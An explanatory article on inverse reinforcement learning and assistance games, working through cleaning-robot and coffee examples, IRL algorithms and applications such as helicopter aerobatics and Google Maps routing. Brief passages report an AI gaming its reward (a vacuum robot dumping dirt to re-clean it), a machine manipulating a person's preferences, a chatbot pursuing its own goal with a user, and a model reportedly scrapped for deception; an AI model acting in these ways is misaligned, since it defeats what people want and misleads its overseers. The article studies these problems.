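# Inferring one person's values: inverse reinforcement learning and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

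## What does it mean to align a machine with one person?

Value alignment is the problem of getting a machine to act on what people want, including what nobody has managed to write down. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) approaches this by inferring what a person wants from their behaviour. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which researchers now usually call the assistance game, treats the person and the machine as a team working toward the person's goal, which only the person knows. Both start with one machine and one person, and even this seemingly simple case involves much of the difficulty of alignment.

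Both methods respond to the worry that a machine can do harm by achieving a wrongly stated objective. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that if people use a machine whose operation they cannot effectively interfere with, they need to be certain that the goal they have built into it is "the purpose which we really desire". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) begins with Wiener's warning and adds an example from the AI textbook by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Peter Norvig. A designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The best policy under that reward is to repeatedly clean up the dirt and dump it back on the floor, and a more capable robot would only do this faster.

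### The objective of a cleaning machine

Suppose one person shares a flat with such a machine, and time runs in hours. At any hour the kitchen floor is dirty or clean, and the person is working in the next room or out. These two facts make up the state, s. The machine can vacuum, dump its dustbin on the floor, or wait, and its choice is the action, a. Transition probabilities, T(s' | s, a), give the chance of each next state, s', after the machine acts. A reward function, R(s, a), gives each pair of state and action a number that measures how good it is for the person. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

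A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each state. To compare policies one needs a score for the whole run of rewards, and the usual score is the discounted return:

r0 + gamma·r1 + gamma²·r2 + …

Here r0 is the reward in the first hour, r1 the reward in the next, and gamma is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose gamma is 0.9 and the only new dirt is what the machine dumps. A machine that cleans once and then waits picks up one load of dirt, for a return of 1. A machine that cleans and dumps in alternate hours gets a return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3, which explains the vacuum robot's behaviour.

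| What the designer rewards | Return from cleaning once, then waiting | Return from cleaning and dumping in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each load of dirt picked up | 1 | 5.3 |
| 1 for each hour that ends with a clean floor | 10 | 5.3 |

Rewarding the clean floor instead of the act of cleaning reverses the order, so this particular mistake is easy to fix once somebody has noticed it. But the new reward is still wrong. It doesn't include a penalty for noise, so the machine will vacuum through the person's phone calls, and it covers nothing in the kitchen except the floor. *Reward is not enough* (2022) lists some of what a person means by a clean kitchen: the oven, the work surfaces, spotless wine glasses, no smells. Each item needs its own term in the reward, and each term needs a weight against the others. According to Quanta Magazine (2020), Russell holds that nobody can include and correctly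 weight all the goals, exceptions and caveats, or even know what the right ones are.

Russell calls the usual way of building AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine optimises it, the "standard model". Writing in 2022 for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he granted that the model had been increasingly successful, but predicted that it would become untenable in real-world use because objectives are so hard to specify completely and correctly. He calls the resulting failure the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and so lost his food and family. The idea first described hand-written reward functions, but it also applies to prompts, which are easier to write and leave at least as much unspecified. Walsh (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, applies it to a badly thought-out prompt given to an advanced AI system.

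### Acting without knowing the reward

The alternative is to leave part of the reward open and let the machine learn it. If theta stands for the unknown part, the reward becomes R(s, a; theta). Suppose the person in the flat gains 1 for each hour that ends with a clean floor and loses theta for each hour the machine vacuums while they are working next door. The floor is dirty, and the person will go out in an hour. If the machine vacuums at once, the first hour brings 1 − theta. If it waits until the person has left, the first hour brings 0. After that, both plans earn the same reward. The machine should therefore vacuum at once if theta is below 1 and wait if theta is above 1.

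Now suppose theta is either 0 (the person does not notice the noise) or 1.6 (the person hates it), and the machine's initial belief gives each a probability of one half. The expected value of vacuuming at once is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so on this belief it should vacuum. Then the dishwasher starts up, and the person shuts the study door. Suppose a person who hates noise would shut the door 80% of the time, and a person who does not notice it would do so 20% of the time, perhaps because of a draught. The machine updates its belief using Bayes' rule, multiplying each old probability by the chance of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so they add up to one.

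P(theta = 1.6 | door shut) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The expected cost of the noise rises to 1.28, vacuuming at once is now worth −0.28, and the machine should wait.

The calculation depends on the designer's model of how this person behaves, which is the 80% and the 20%, and on the designer's choice of possible values for theta. If the person shuts the door every afternoon for a video call, the model is wrong, and the machine reaches a false conclusion even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly. Bayes' rule also only redistributes probability among the values of theta that the designer included. If the person objects to daytime vacuuming because it frightens the cat, and the reward function has no term for the cat, the machine can't learn this however often the person shuts the door.

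A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state and must act on a belief about it. In the flat, the hidden part is theta. This changes which actions are good, because information now has a value that we can calculate. Suppose the machine can ask, without penalty, whether the noise is a bother, and the person answers truthfully. Half the time the answer is no, and the machine vacuums for a gain of 1. Half the time the answer is yes, and it waits for a gain of 0. The average gain is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for vacuuming on the original belief, so the question is worth 0.3. Under the standard model the same question is worth nothing, since there is no theta to ask about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best joint behaviour in an assistance game reduces to solving a POMDP in which the machine needs to track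 only the current state and its belief about theta.

### What "one person" leaves out

The person a machine acts for is its principal. The term comes from economics, where the principal–agent problem is how an employer can set incentives so that an employee with desires of his own serves the employer's interest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the machine's case is different in kind because a machine comes without desires. In their view, its misalignment arises entirely from missing information, so if anyone could write down the correct reward function, a programmer could solve the problem by installing it.

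This account is reasonable for a planning robot but much less secure for a language model. Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, argues that training a system to imitate people, who pursue goals, is likely to give the system similar goals, which it will then pursue for itself. His example is the chatbot that tries to talk a user into marriage, which is a normal goal for a human but a deviant one for a machine. If he is right, a machine could have perfect information about its principal and still be misaligned. IRL and CIRL do not address that failure, because they assume that the machine will optimise whatever reward function it ends up with and deal only with how it could end up with the right one.

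In the single-principal problem, one person has reward parameters theta, which the machine does not know, and the machine must make the return as high as possible, as measured by that person's reward function. A machine that watches someone stumble towards the kettle every morning should conclude that the person wants coffee, without adopting the goal of getting coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this case to distinguish learning a person's reward function from adopting it.

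Finding out what the person wants is also a different job from acting well on it. The cleaning machine might have exactly the right theta and still vacuum at the wrong moment because it mispredicted when the person would be home. Ordinary engineering improvements should reduce such failures of prediction or planning, but they don't help a machine with the wrong theta, as the vacuum robot shows. In practice the two jobs overlap, since a machine that can ask questions does some of its learning by acting, but knowing which job failed is still useful when something goes wrong.

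Combining what several people want is a further task. Suppose a flatmate moves in who likes a spotless floor and sleeps through anything. The machine could learn both people's parameters perfectly and still have no way to decide when to vacuum, because watching them does not settle how much each person's comfort should count. This question doesn't arise with a single principal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave it for later work, suggesting an extension in which the machine serves a group whose members may have competing objectives.

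### Where the question came from

Engineers studied a version of the inference problem long before anyone applied it to human values. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 which functions the rule controlling a given dynamical system was designed to optimise. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the question to machine learning by asking which reward an observed agent is optimising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem for Markov decision processes (MDPs), characterised the set of all reward functions that would make an observed policy optimal, and gave three algorithms for choosing among them. The 2016 CIRL paper then treated the observed person as a player in a game with the machine,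 which gives the person a reason to teach it.

The aims of inverse reinforcement learning have changed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes the two motivations that Ng and Russell gave in 2000, which were to model how humans and animals learn and to build an agent that "can behave successfully in a particular domain". Neither is about keeping a powerful machine aligned with someone's values. Ng and Russell also had a practical reason to want the reward function and not just a copy of the behaviour, since the reward function is often a far more compact description. Someone may vacuum on Saturday mornings only because they have time then. A machine that copies the behaviour will vacuum on Saturdays, while one that has the reward function can pick any hour when the flat is empty.

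The assumptions of the early work suit its aims. When a skilled driver shows a machine how to drive, it is reasonable to assume that the driver's actions are close to the best available. It is much less obvious that people are experts at living by their own values. The shared mathematics makes the step from learning a task to learning what someone cares about look smaller than it is.

### Russell's objection to "alignment"

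Russell no longer likes the term "alignment." In October 2026 he gave an interview to the technology publication The Information, published as *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. It was prompted by OpenAI's decision the week before to scrap the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said. According to *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, he recalled first using the term in 2014 and said he now regrets it. In his view, people take it to mean that the only solution is to build perfectly aligned machines that know exactly what we want and help us get it. He considers that goal unattainable. He also rejects the idea that we align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

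In the interview, he again criticized the fixed objective. He said the standard model worked in the laboratory because the machines could do so little. If a robot can only move around a building and is told to go to the lift, a person can foresee nearly everything that might follow. That is no longer true once the machine can act in many ways in the outside world.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes three principles. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. This proposal stays close to alignment, since the machine still has the single objective of giving people what they want, but nobody has to be able to specify in advance what that is. A standard-model machine maximises return under a known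 reward function R, while Russell's machine maximises expected return under its current belief about theta, the unknown parameters of the reward function, and keeps revising that belief. Perfect alignment would mean that the belief had settled on the truth. Russell does not expect that, but is betting that a machine that allows for its own uncertainty will do tolerably well anyway.

In the 2024 talk, Russell says he expects such a machine to defer to people and change only what it is sure they want changed. A cleaning machine that cannot tell whether the papers on the floor are rubbish would leave them where they are. In the extreme case, the machine would let people switch it off. Russell hopes for more than good behaviour in tests, because he thinks one can prove, "under certain assumptions", that people will be happy with the result. In September 2026, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати,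 а сертифікувати* (2026), he also argued that developers should have to get new AI systems certified as safe before launch, as aircraft makers do with new planes. Such a proof could support a certificate, but only if its assumptions hold for the people who will live with the machine.

Russell said in 2024 that the work was unfinished and that nobody should replace ChatGPT with an assistance-game solver yet. People are not fully rational, and a machine that learns from their behaviour has to allow for that. Their preferences can also change, so a machine can satisfy people by manipulating what they want, which Russell wants to rule out. The cleaning machine, for instance, could do well by getting the person used to a dirty floor.

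## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer a reward from behaviour?

An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm starts from an MDP with no reward function and a set of demonstrations, which are records of the person's behaviour. It returns a reward function, or a range of them, that would explain the behaviour. This requires an assumption about how well the person acts and a way to choose among candidates, because many rewards fit the same behaviour.

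### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

The earliest algorithms assume that the person acts perfectly. Suppose the person in the flat can wipe the kitchen each night, so that it is clean the next morning, or skip wiping, so that it is dirty, and the person always wipes. If the reward depends only on the state, wiping is the best action only if a clean morning is worth at least as much as a dirty one, counting everything that follows. The person will wipe the next night either way, so both mornings lead to the same future. The condition therefore reduces to R(clean) ≥ R(dirty), and even a year of observation adds no further constraint.

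*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives the general condition for any finite MDP. For every alternative action a,

(P1 − Pa)(I − gamma·P1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, P1 holds the transition probabilities under the person's own actions, Pa holds those under the alternative, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − gamma·P1)⁻¹ R lists each state's value, which is the discounted return from that state if the person keeps acting the same way. So the condition requires the person's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those the alternative would lead to.

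A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes. The algorithm looks for the reward that makes the person's action beat the next best one by the widest margin, with a cap on the size of any reward. It also subtracts a penalty from that margin, equal to lambda times the total size of the rewards, which pushes most of them to zero. The objective and constraints are linear, so a standard linear-programming solver finds the answer quickly.

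In the kitchen example, with a cap of 1 and the margin summed over both states, any lambda below 2 gives a reward of +1 for clean and −1 for dirty, while any lambda above 2 gives zero for both. The method infers the same reward for someone who loathes dirt and someone who barely minds it, because the cap and the penalty set the size of the reward.

The condition also requires the person's complete policy, but in practice a machine has only some demonstrations. Ng and Russell therefore described the reward as a weighted sum of features (measurable properties of a state) and searched for weights under which the demonstrations earn more reward than a growing list of other policies. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) call this algorithm an important first step but not very practical.

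### Matching the person's totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the growing list of rival policies. They looked for a policy that does as well as the person under the person's own reward, without trying to identify that reward.

Let phi(s) be the list of a state's features, each between 0 and 1, and let the reward be theta·phi(s), the sum of the features weighted by theta. Abbeel and Ng define a policy's feature expectations, mu, as the total amount of each feature the policy produces over time, with later hours discounted as before. Because the reward is linear in the features, the value of a policy is theta·mu.

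Suppose the person's routine yields a total of 8 for clean hours and 6 for quiet hours. If the person weights cleanliness at 0.7 and quiet at 0.3, the routine is worth 7.4. If the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, it is worth 6.4. A machine whose policy also yields 8 and 6 has the same value as the routine in both cases, so it can match the person without identifying the right weights. If the two lists of totals are only within a distance epsilon of each other, and the sizes of the weights sum to at most 1, the two values differ by at most epsilon.

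The algorithm reaches such a match in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its totals.
2. Find the weights under which the person outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most epsilon, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

When the loop stops, for every choice of weights, some policy on the list scores at most epsilon below the person. The designer can inspect the list and pick a policy, or the machine can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities chosen so that the average totals match the person's.

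Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, and they give a number of demonstrations that is sufficient. For k features, a discount factor of gamma, a permitted error of epsilon and a permitted failure probability of delta, that number is 2k/(epsilon(1 − gamma))² × log(2k/delta). With three features, a gamma of 0.9, an error of 0.5 and 95% confidence, it is about 11,500. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a particular task may need far fewer demonstrations.

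The list of features may also omit something the person cares about. The machine's shortfall then has an upper bound proportional to the largest reward the features fail to capture. This is reassuring for small omissions, but not for the cat if the person cares about it a great deal.

Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the weights from the last round need not resemble the person's, because they are only the weights that best distinguished the person's behaviour from the machine's latest attempts. Inferring what the person values, and how confident to be in that inference, requires a different method.

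### A probability for each reward

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single answer with a probability distribution over reward functions. They also dropped the assumption that the person never errs. Let Q*(s, a; theta) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, under reward parameters theta. The person then picks each action with a probability proportional to

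exp(beta × Q*(s, a; theta))

In this model, called Boltzmann rationality, better actions are more likely, small mistakes are more likely than large ones, and beta measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the person follows one policy throughout, so the probability of a whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its actions. Bayes' rule then uses this probability to turn a prior over theta into a posterior, the belief about theta after seeing the demonstration.

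Take a person who chooses between coffee and tea each morning. Under theta-1, coffee is worth 1 and tea 0; under theta-2, the reverse. The machine starts with an even prior, and beta is 2. If theta-1 is true, the chance of coffee is e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and if theta-2 is true it is 0.12. After one coffee,

P(theta-1 | coffee) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

If the person chooses coffee again, the probability of theta-1 rises to 0.98. Each choice of coffee multiplies the odds of theta-1 by e to the power beta, about 7.4 here, and each choice of tea divides them by the same factor.

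| beta | P(theta-1) after one coffee | After two | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | above 0.9999 |
| 10 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |

At a beta of 0, the person chooses at random, and the machine learns nothing from any number of mornings. At a very large beta, one cup of coffee makes the machine almost certain that the person prefers coffee. If the person has tea the next day, perhaps just because they like variety, the machine goes back to even odds for any finite beta. In the limit of perfect reliability, however, coffee followed by tea is impossible under both hypotheses, so Bayes' rule is undefined.

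The prior also matters more when demonstrations are few. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior if one knows nothing about the reward, a prior concentrated near zero if most states are probably unimportant, and one with peaks at both extremes for tasks with a clear goal. They also prove that Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns the single most probable reward when the person's policy is optimal and fully known and the prior is a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero. The algorithm's penalty on large rewards is in effect this prior.

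Ramachandran and Amir prove that a machine minimises its expected loss by following the policy that is optimal for the average reward function under its posterior. After one coffee, the average reward is 0.88 for coffee and 0.12 for tea, so the machine makes coffee. The proof applies only to a machine that has finished learning and can no longer ask questions.

Computing the posterior exactly is feasible only for tiny problems, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, starts at a random reward function and repeatedly proposes a small change, which it accepts or rejects by comparing the posterior probability before and after. The average of many samples estimates the posterior mean of the reward function.

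They tested this on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect demonstrator, one that had stopped learning before it reached the best policy and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method's reward estimates were closer to the true reward than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and acting on them lost less value. The test somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because Ng and Russell's algorithm assumes a perfect demonstrator.

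The main drawback is the amount of computation required. To score a proposed reward, the sampler must solve a planning problem to find the optimal values under that reward, perhaps thousands of times over. PolicyWalk saves some work by reusing the previous solution. Even so, Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judged that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) greatly reduces the computation needed for each sampling step, scales better than PolicyWalk and extends sampling to continuous state spaces.

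### Maximum entropy

A subtler problem is that applying Boltzmann rationality one action at a time can give equally good routes different probabilities. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road and then split. Under this model, a driver who chooses at each junction takes the separate route half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. On the way back, the junctions come in a different order and the probabilities change. A machine using this model would therefore mistake effects of the road layout for the driver's preferences.

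Ziebart and colleagues apply the exponential rule to whole paths instead. If f(path) lists the feature totals along a path, then

P(path | theta) = exp(theta·f(path)) / Z(theta)

where Z(theta) is the sum of the exponentials over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Equally good routes now get equal probability. The formula has no separate beta because the weights absorb it: a reliable person simply has larger weights.

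The formula follows from the principle of maximum entropy, which recommends choosing, among all distributions that fit the data, the one that is otherwise most uncertain. Abbeel and Ng had asked only that the machine match the person's feature totals, and many different mixtures of policies can do that. Maximum entropy selects the distribution over paths that matches the totals and commits to nothing further. The same distribution also makes the observed demonstrations as probable as possible, so fitting theta becomes a maximum-likelihood problem. The slope of the log-likelihood is

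observed feature totals − expected feature totals under theta

Suppose the person drinks coffee on 75% of mornings and tea on the rest, and both weights start at zero. The model predicts 50% coffee, so the slope is +0.25 for coffee and −0.25 for tea. A step of that size changes the weights to 0.25 and −0.25, which raises the predicted share of coffee to 62%. The steps shrink as the prediction improves and stop when coffee's weight exceeds tea's by 1.10, which gives a prediction of 75%. A real task has too many possible paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to find the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying these visits by the states' features and adding the results gives the expected feature totals.

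Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. For 53% of the 7,403 trips that the model had not seen, its most likely route matched at least 90% of the route the driver took. The action-by-action model matched as closely on 50 to 51% of trips, and predicting the fastest route did so on 43%. The gain from the better likelihood is statistically significant but small compared with the gain from learning the drivers' preferences at all. The weights describe the drivers collectively, and a single principal would supply far fewer trips.

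The path formula works when each action has only one possible result. The obvious way to extend it to chance is to multiply each path's weight by the probability of its outcomes, but Gleave and Toyer show that this makes the modelled person seek risk. Suppose a safe route is worth 5, and a shortcut is worth 10 with a probability of 0.1 and −100 otherwise. On average the shortcut is worth −89. But the extended formula gives the lucky path a weight of 0.1 × e¹⁰, about 15 times the safe route's e⁵, as though the person could choose to be lucky. A machine using this formula that watched someone sensibly take the safe route would have to conclude that a successful shortcut was worth less than 7.3 to them.

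Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, fixes this by counting only the randomness in the person's own choices. It replaces the usual planning equations with softened ones:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a; theta) + gamma × expected V(s′)

V(s) = log of the sum over actions of exp(Q(s, a))

In state s, the person takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The first equation averages over what might happen next, so bad outcomes count in proportion to their probability. Gleave and Toyer call this the most popular formulation of IRL.

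### Neural networks, adversaries and regressions

Linear rewards depend on someone choosing good features. Gleave and Toyer explain that the maximum-likelihood version can use a neural network instead of a linear reward. The slope of the log-likelihood is then the observed minus the expected gradient of the network's output. The original argument from matching feature totals no longer holds, but the method still seems to work well in practice. Maximum Entropy Deep IRL, an early system of this kind, learned rewards directly from pixels in toy grid worlds.

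The expected term still takes a lot of computation, since the planning problem must be solved again after every change to the reward. It also requires knowing the transition probabilities; *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that without them one must learn a model of the environment or work from samples. Adversarial methods work from samples. They train one network, the discriminator, to distinguish the person's behaviour from the machine's, while training the machine's policy to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the person's. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out that Abbeel and Ng's loop already had this structure, since step 2 trains a classifier to pick out the person and step 4 searches for a policy that the classifier labels as the person's.

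In adversarial IRL, the designer structures the discriminator so that a reward function can be extracted from it. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) traces the method's derivation to maximum causal entropy IRL. Gleave and Toyer report that adversarial IRL and the related method of guided cost learning scaled to controlling simulated bodies with continuous movements, which earlier methods had not achieved. The behaviour adversarial IRL learns is more dependable than the reward it infers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that it recovers the true reward only under strong conditions, such as a reward that depends only on the state and actions whose results are deterministic.

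The 2025 paper separates the two jobs. Its method, Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward (GenPQR), begins with the observation that under the softened equations one reward always fits perfectly: the logarithm of the probability with which the person takes each action. What remains is to convert it into a reward that means something, and for that the designer has to fix a reference point, for instance that doing nothing is worth zero in every state. GenPQR then works in three steps:

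1. Train a classifier to predict the person's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
2. Treat those logarithms as rewards, and use regression to estimate the long-run value of each action if the person did nothing from then on.
3. Subtract the value of doing nothing from the value of each action. The difference is the reward.

The coffee drinker's choice has no future consequences, so the second step changes nothing. The logarithms of 0.75 and 0.25 are −0.29 and −1.39. If tea is the reference point, coffee has a reward of 1.10, the same gap that the maximum entropy method reached by small steps. In the paper's experiments, GenPQR recovered rewards better than DeepPQR, an earlier method built on the same idea, and stayed accurate as the number of actions grew. The steps can use any well-tested classifier or regression tool, which removes much of the delicate joint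 training. The designer still has to choose the reference point. If that reference is doing nothing, and doing nothing is unpleasant for the person in some states, the rewards inferred for those states will be wrong.

### Why not copy the behaviour?

GenPQR's first step, called behavioural cloning, is a complete imitation method by itself. It treats the demonstrations as labelled examples and trains a model to predict what the person would do. Lecture notes from McGill University (2024) list a driving system from 1989 and a flight-simulator pilot from 1992 among the method's notable successes.

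Copying an expert's actions can fail when conditions change. In Abbeel and Ng's example of motorway driving, blindly repeating an expert's path fails because the traffic is different each time. A broader model can generalise across traffic patterns, but it has little information about situations unlike any the expert faced. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), even a slight change in how the environment responds is likely to make a learned policy unusable, whereas the reward function still applies and the machine can use it to make a new plan.

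Economists estimate preferences for the same reason. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. Because the tax had varied so little, the researchers could not tell directly from past behaviour what Danes would do if it fell. They inferred what car buyers wanted from their choices under the existing tax, then computed what the same people would choose under other tax rates.

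According to the 2025 paper, if the environment and the discount factor stay the same, the logarithms of the person's action probabilities are enough to compare any two policies by the person's own reward, with no further reward inference. A cleaning machine that stays in one flat might therefore do nearly as well by working from the person's habits as by inferring their reward. If the environment changes, the exact reward matters, and so does the reference point used to fix it. The survey's claim that a reward carries over to a new environment holds for the person's true reward, but may not hold for one that merely fits the old behaviour.

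### Corrections, comparisons and written rewards

A demonstration is only one kind of evidence about what someone wants. People also push a robot's arm aside, say which of two results they prefer, or shout at it to stop. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices. To interpret one, the machine needs the set of options the person was choosing from and a rule, which they call the grounding, that translates each option into behaviour by the machine. The probability of the person's choice c is then

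P(c | theta) = exp(beta × R(behaviour for c; theta)) / sum of the same expression over all options

and Bayes' rule does the rest, exactly as with coffee and tea.

| What the person does | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two runs | The two runs | The run itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every run the person could have shown | The run itself |
| Pushes a robot arm | Every possible push | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
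| Switches the machine off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Staying put, or carrying on as planned |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | The runs that fit the instruction |

The comparison row describes the feedback used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward fitted to people's judgements of its outputs. When beta is very large, the formula becomes a set of hard constraints requiring the chosen option to be at least as good as every other. For demonstrations, this is equivalent to Ng and Russell's assumption of a perfect demonstrator.

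The inference depends on the list of options the person is assumed to have had. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said so. By considering the other instructions the person could have given, the robot can infer that they want it to go somewhere else. The same reasoning gives the wrong answer if the machine has the wrong list. Suppose the person takes coffee because the tea has run out. Coffee was the only option, so its probability was 1 under both theta-1 and theta-2, and the machine should stay at even odds. If its list wrongly includes tea, it moves to 0.88. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk whenever the machine cannot observe the list of options.

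A shared formula lets the machine combine different kinds of evidence by multiplication, with a separate beta for each kind. The machine can also choose which kind to request next by calculating how much information each is expected to provide. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the best request early on, when the machine had little information, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning.

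*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, treats even a written reward function as evidence about the reward its designer intended, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that crosses terrain, but she doesn't consider lava. If the robot meets lava and follows the reward literally, it goes straight across.

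The machine infers the reward a designer intended from the reward they wrote. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that a designer is likely to choose a written reward if it leads to behaviour that is truly good in the training environment. Alice's environments had no lava, so her written reward would have produced the same good behaviour whether she was indifferent to lava or dreaded it. Her choice is equally likely in either case, so the machine's belief about lava stays at its prior. The machine can tell that her reward function gives no evidence about lava, provided that it can recognise lava as a separate kind of terrain.

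Even knowing this, the robot may cross the lava. By Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, a machine that minimises expected loss acts on the average reward. If the robot's prior for lava is evenly balanced between good and bad, that average is neutral and the robot still prefers the shortcut. To stay out, it needs either a prior under which unfamiliar things are expected to be harmful or a planning rule that gives extra weight to the worst possibilities.

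## What has inverse reinforcement learning achieved?

Inverse reinforcement learning has worked best on tasks that a skilled person can demonstrate but that are hard to put into a formula. The early successes were in flying model helicopters and predicting taxi routes, and the largest published application is route planning in Google Maps. More recent work covers self-driving cars, robot arms and language models. RLHF, the standard way of training chatbots on people's preferences, is a closely related method that infers a reward from comparisons.

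### Helicopter aerobatics

Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, made a radio-controlled helicopter perform four manoeuvres that no autonomous helicopter had completed before, including a flip and a roll. Their reward had 24 features, such as the squared error in position and the squared change in the controls from one moment to the next, and each needed a weight. To find the weights, they recorded a pilot flying and ran the feature-matching algorithm of Abbeel and Ng. The weights it produced along the way often led to policies that were unsafe to fly, because the algorithm guarantees only that its finished list of policies contains a good one.

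The researchers therefore set the weights by hand, using a similar method. They compared each flight with the pilot's and changed the weights of the features that differed most. For example, their first flip controller made the helicopter oscillate, which the pilot's flips did not, so they raised the penalty for changing the controls. In one manoeuvre, a fast sideways circle with the tail pointing inwards, the helicopter had a typical position error of 1.5 metres over twelve circuits, whereas expert pilots can keep that up for one or two.

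In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) inferred a helicopter pilot's intended path instead of his reward. The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers kept the best five or so flights. Their algorithm treats these flights as noisy, unevenly timed copies of one ideal flight, and estimates the ideal flight and the timing of each copy. The researchers then chose a reward that penalises straying from the ideal path, and found that many such rewards worked.

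This let them teach the helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour. In the "tic-toc", the helicopter points its tail towards the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. The researchers had repeatedly failed to specify a path for it by hand, but the helicopter flew the inferred path on its first attempt. It also made 25 landings with the engine off, all without damage. The pilot agreed that it flew the aerobatics better than he had in his demonstrations.

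The machine could fly better than the pilot it learned from because his errors varied. One loop was too flat and the next too narrow, so the algorithm could infer what he was aiming at by combining several flawed flights. An error he made every time would have looked like part of his intention. The researchers guarded against some such errors by building in prior knowledge, for instance that a good flip stays in one place.

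### From taxis to Google Maps

The 2008 taxi study by Ziebart and colleagues, which predicted drivers' routes better than travel times alone did, also shows what an inferred reward contains. Their map of the Pittsburgh area had more than 300,000 road segments. They described a route by 22 totals, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and learned a weight for each. Every extra road segment carried a penalty equal to 1.4 seconds of travel time, which counts against routes made of many short streets. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) also used the drivers' data to predict the next turn, and to predict the destination from the first part of a trip.

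In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to the world's roads. Their MDP has 200 million states, and they trained on 110 million trips by people navigating with the app. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly.

| How the route was chosen | Exact matches, car trips worldwide |
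|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% |
| Fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for U-turns, unpaved roads and the like | 42.8% |
| Inferred reward | 49.6% |

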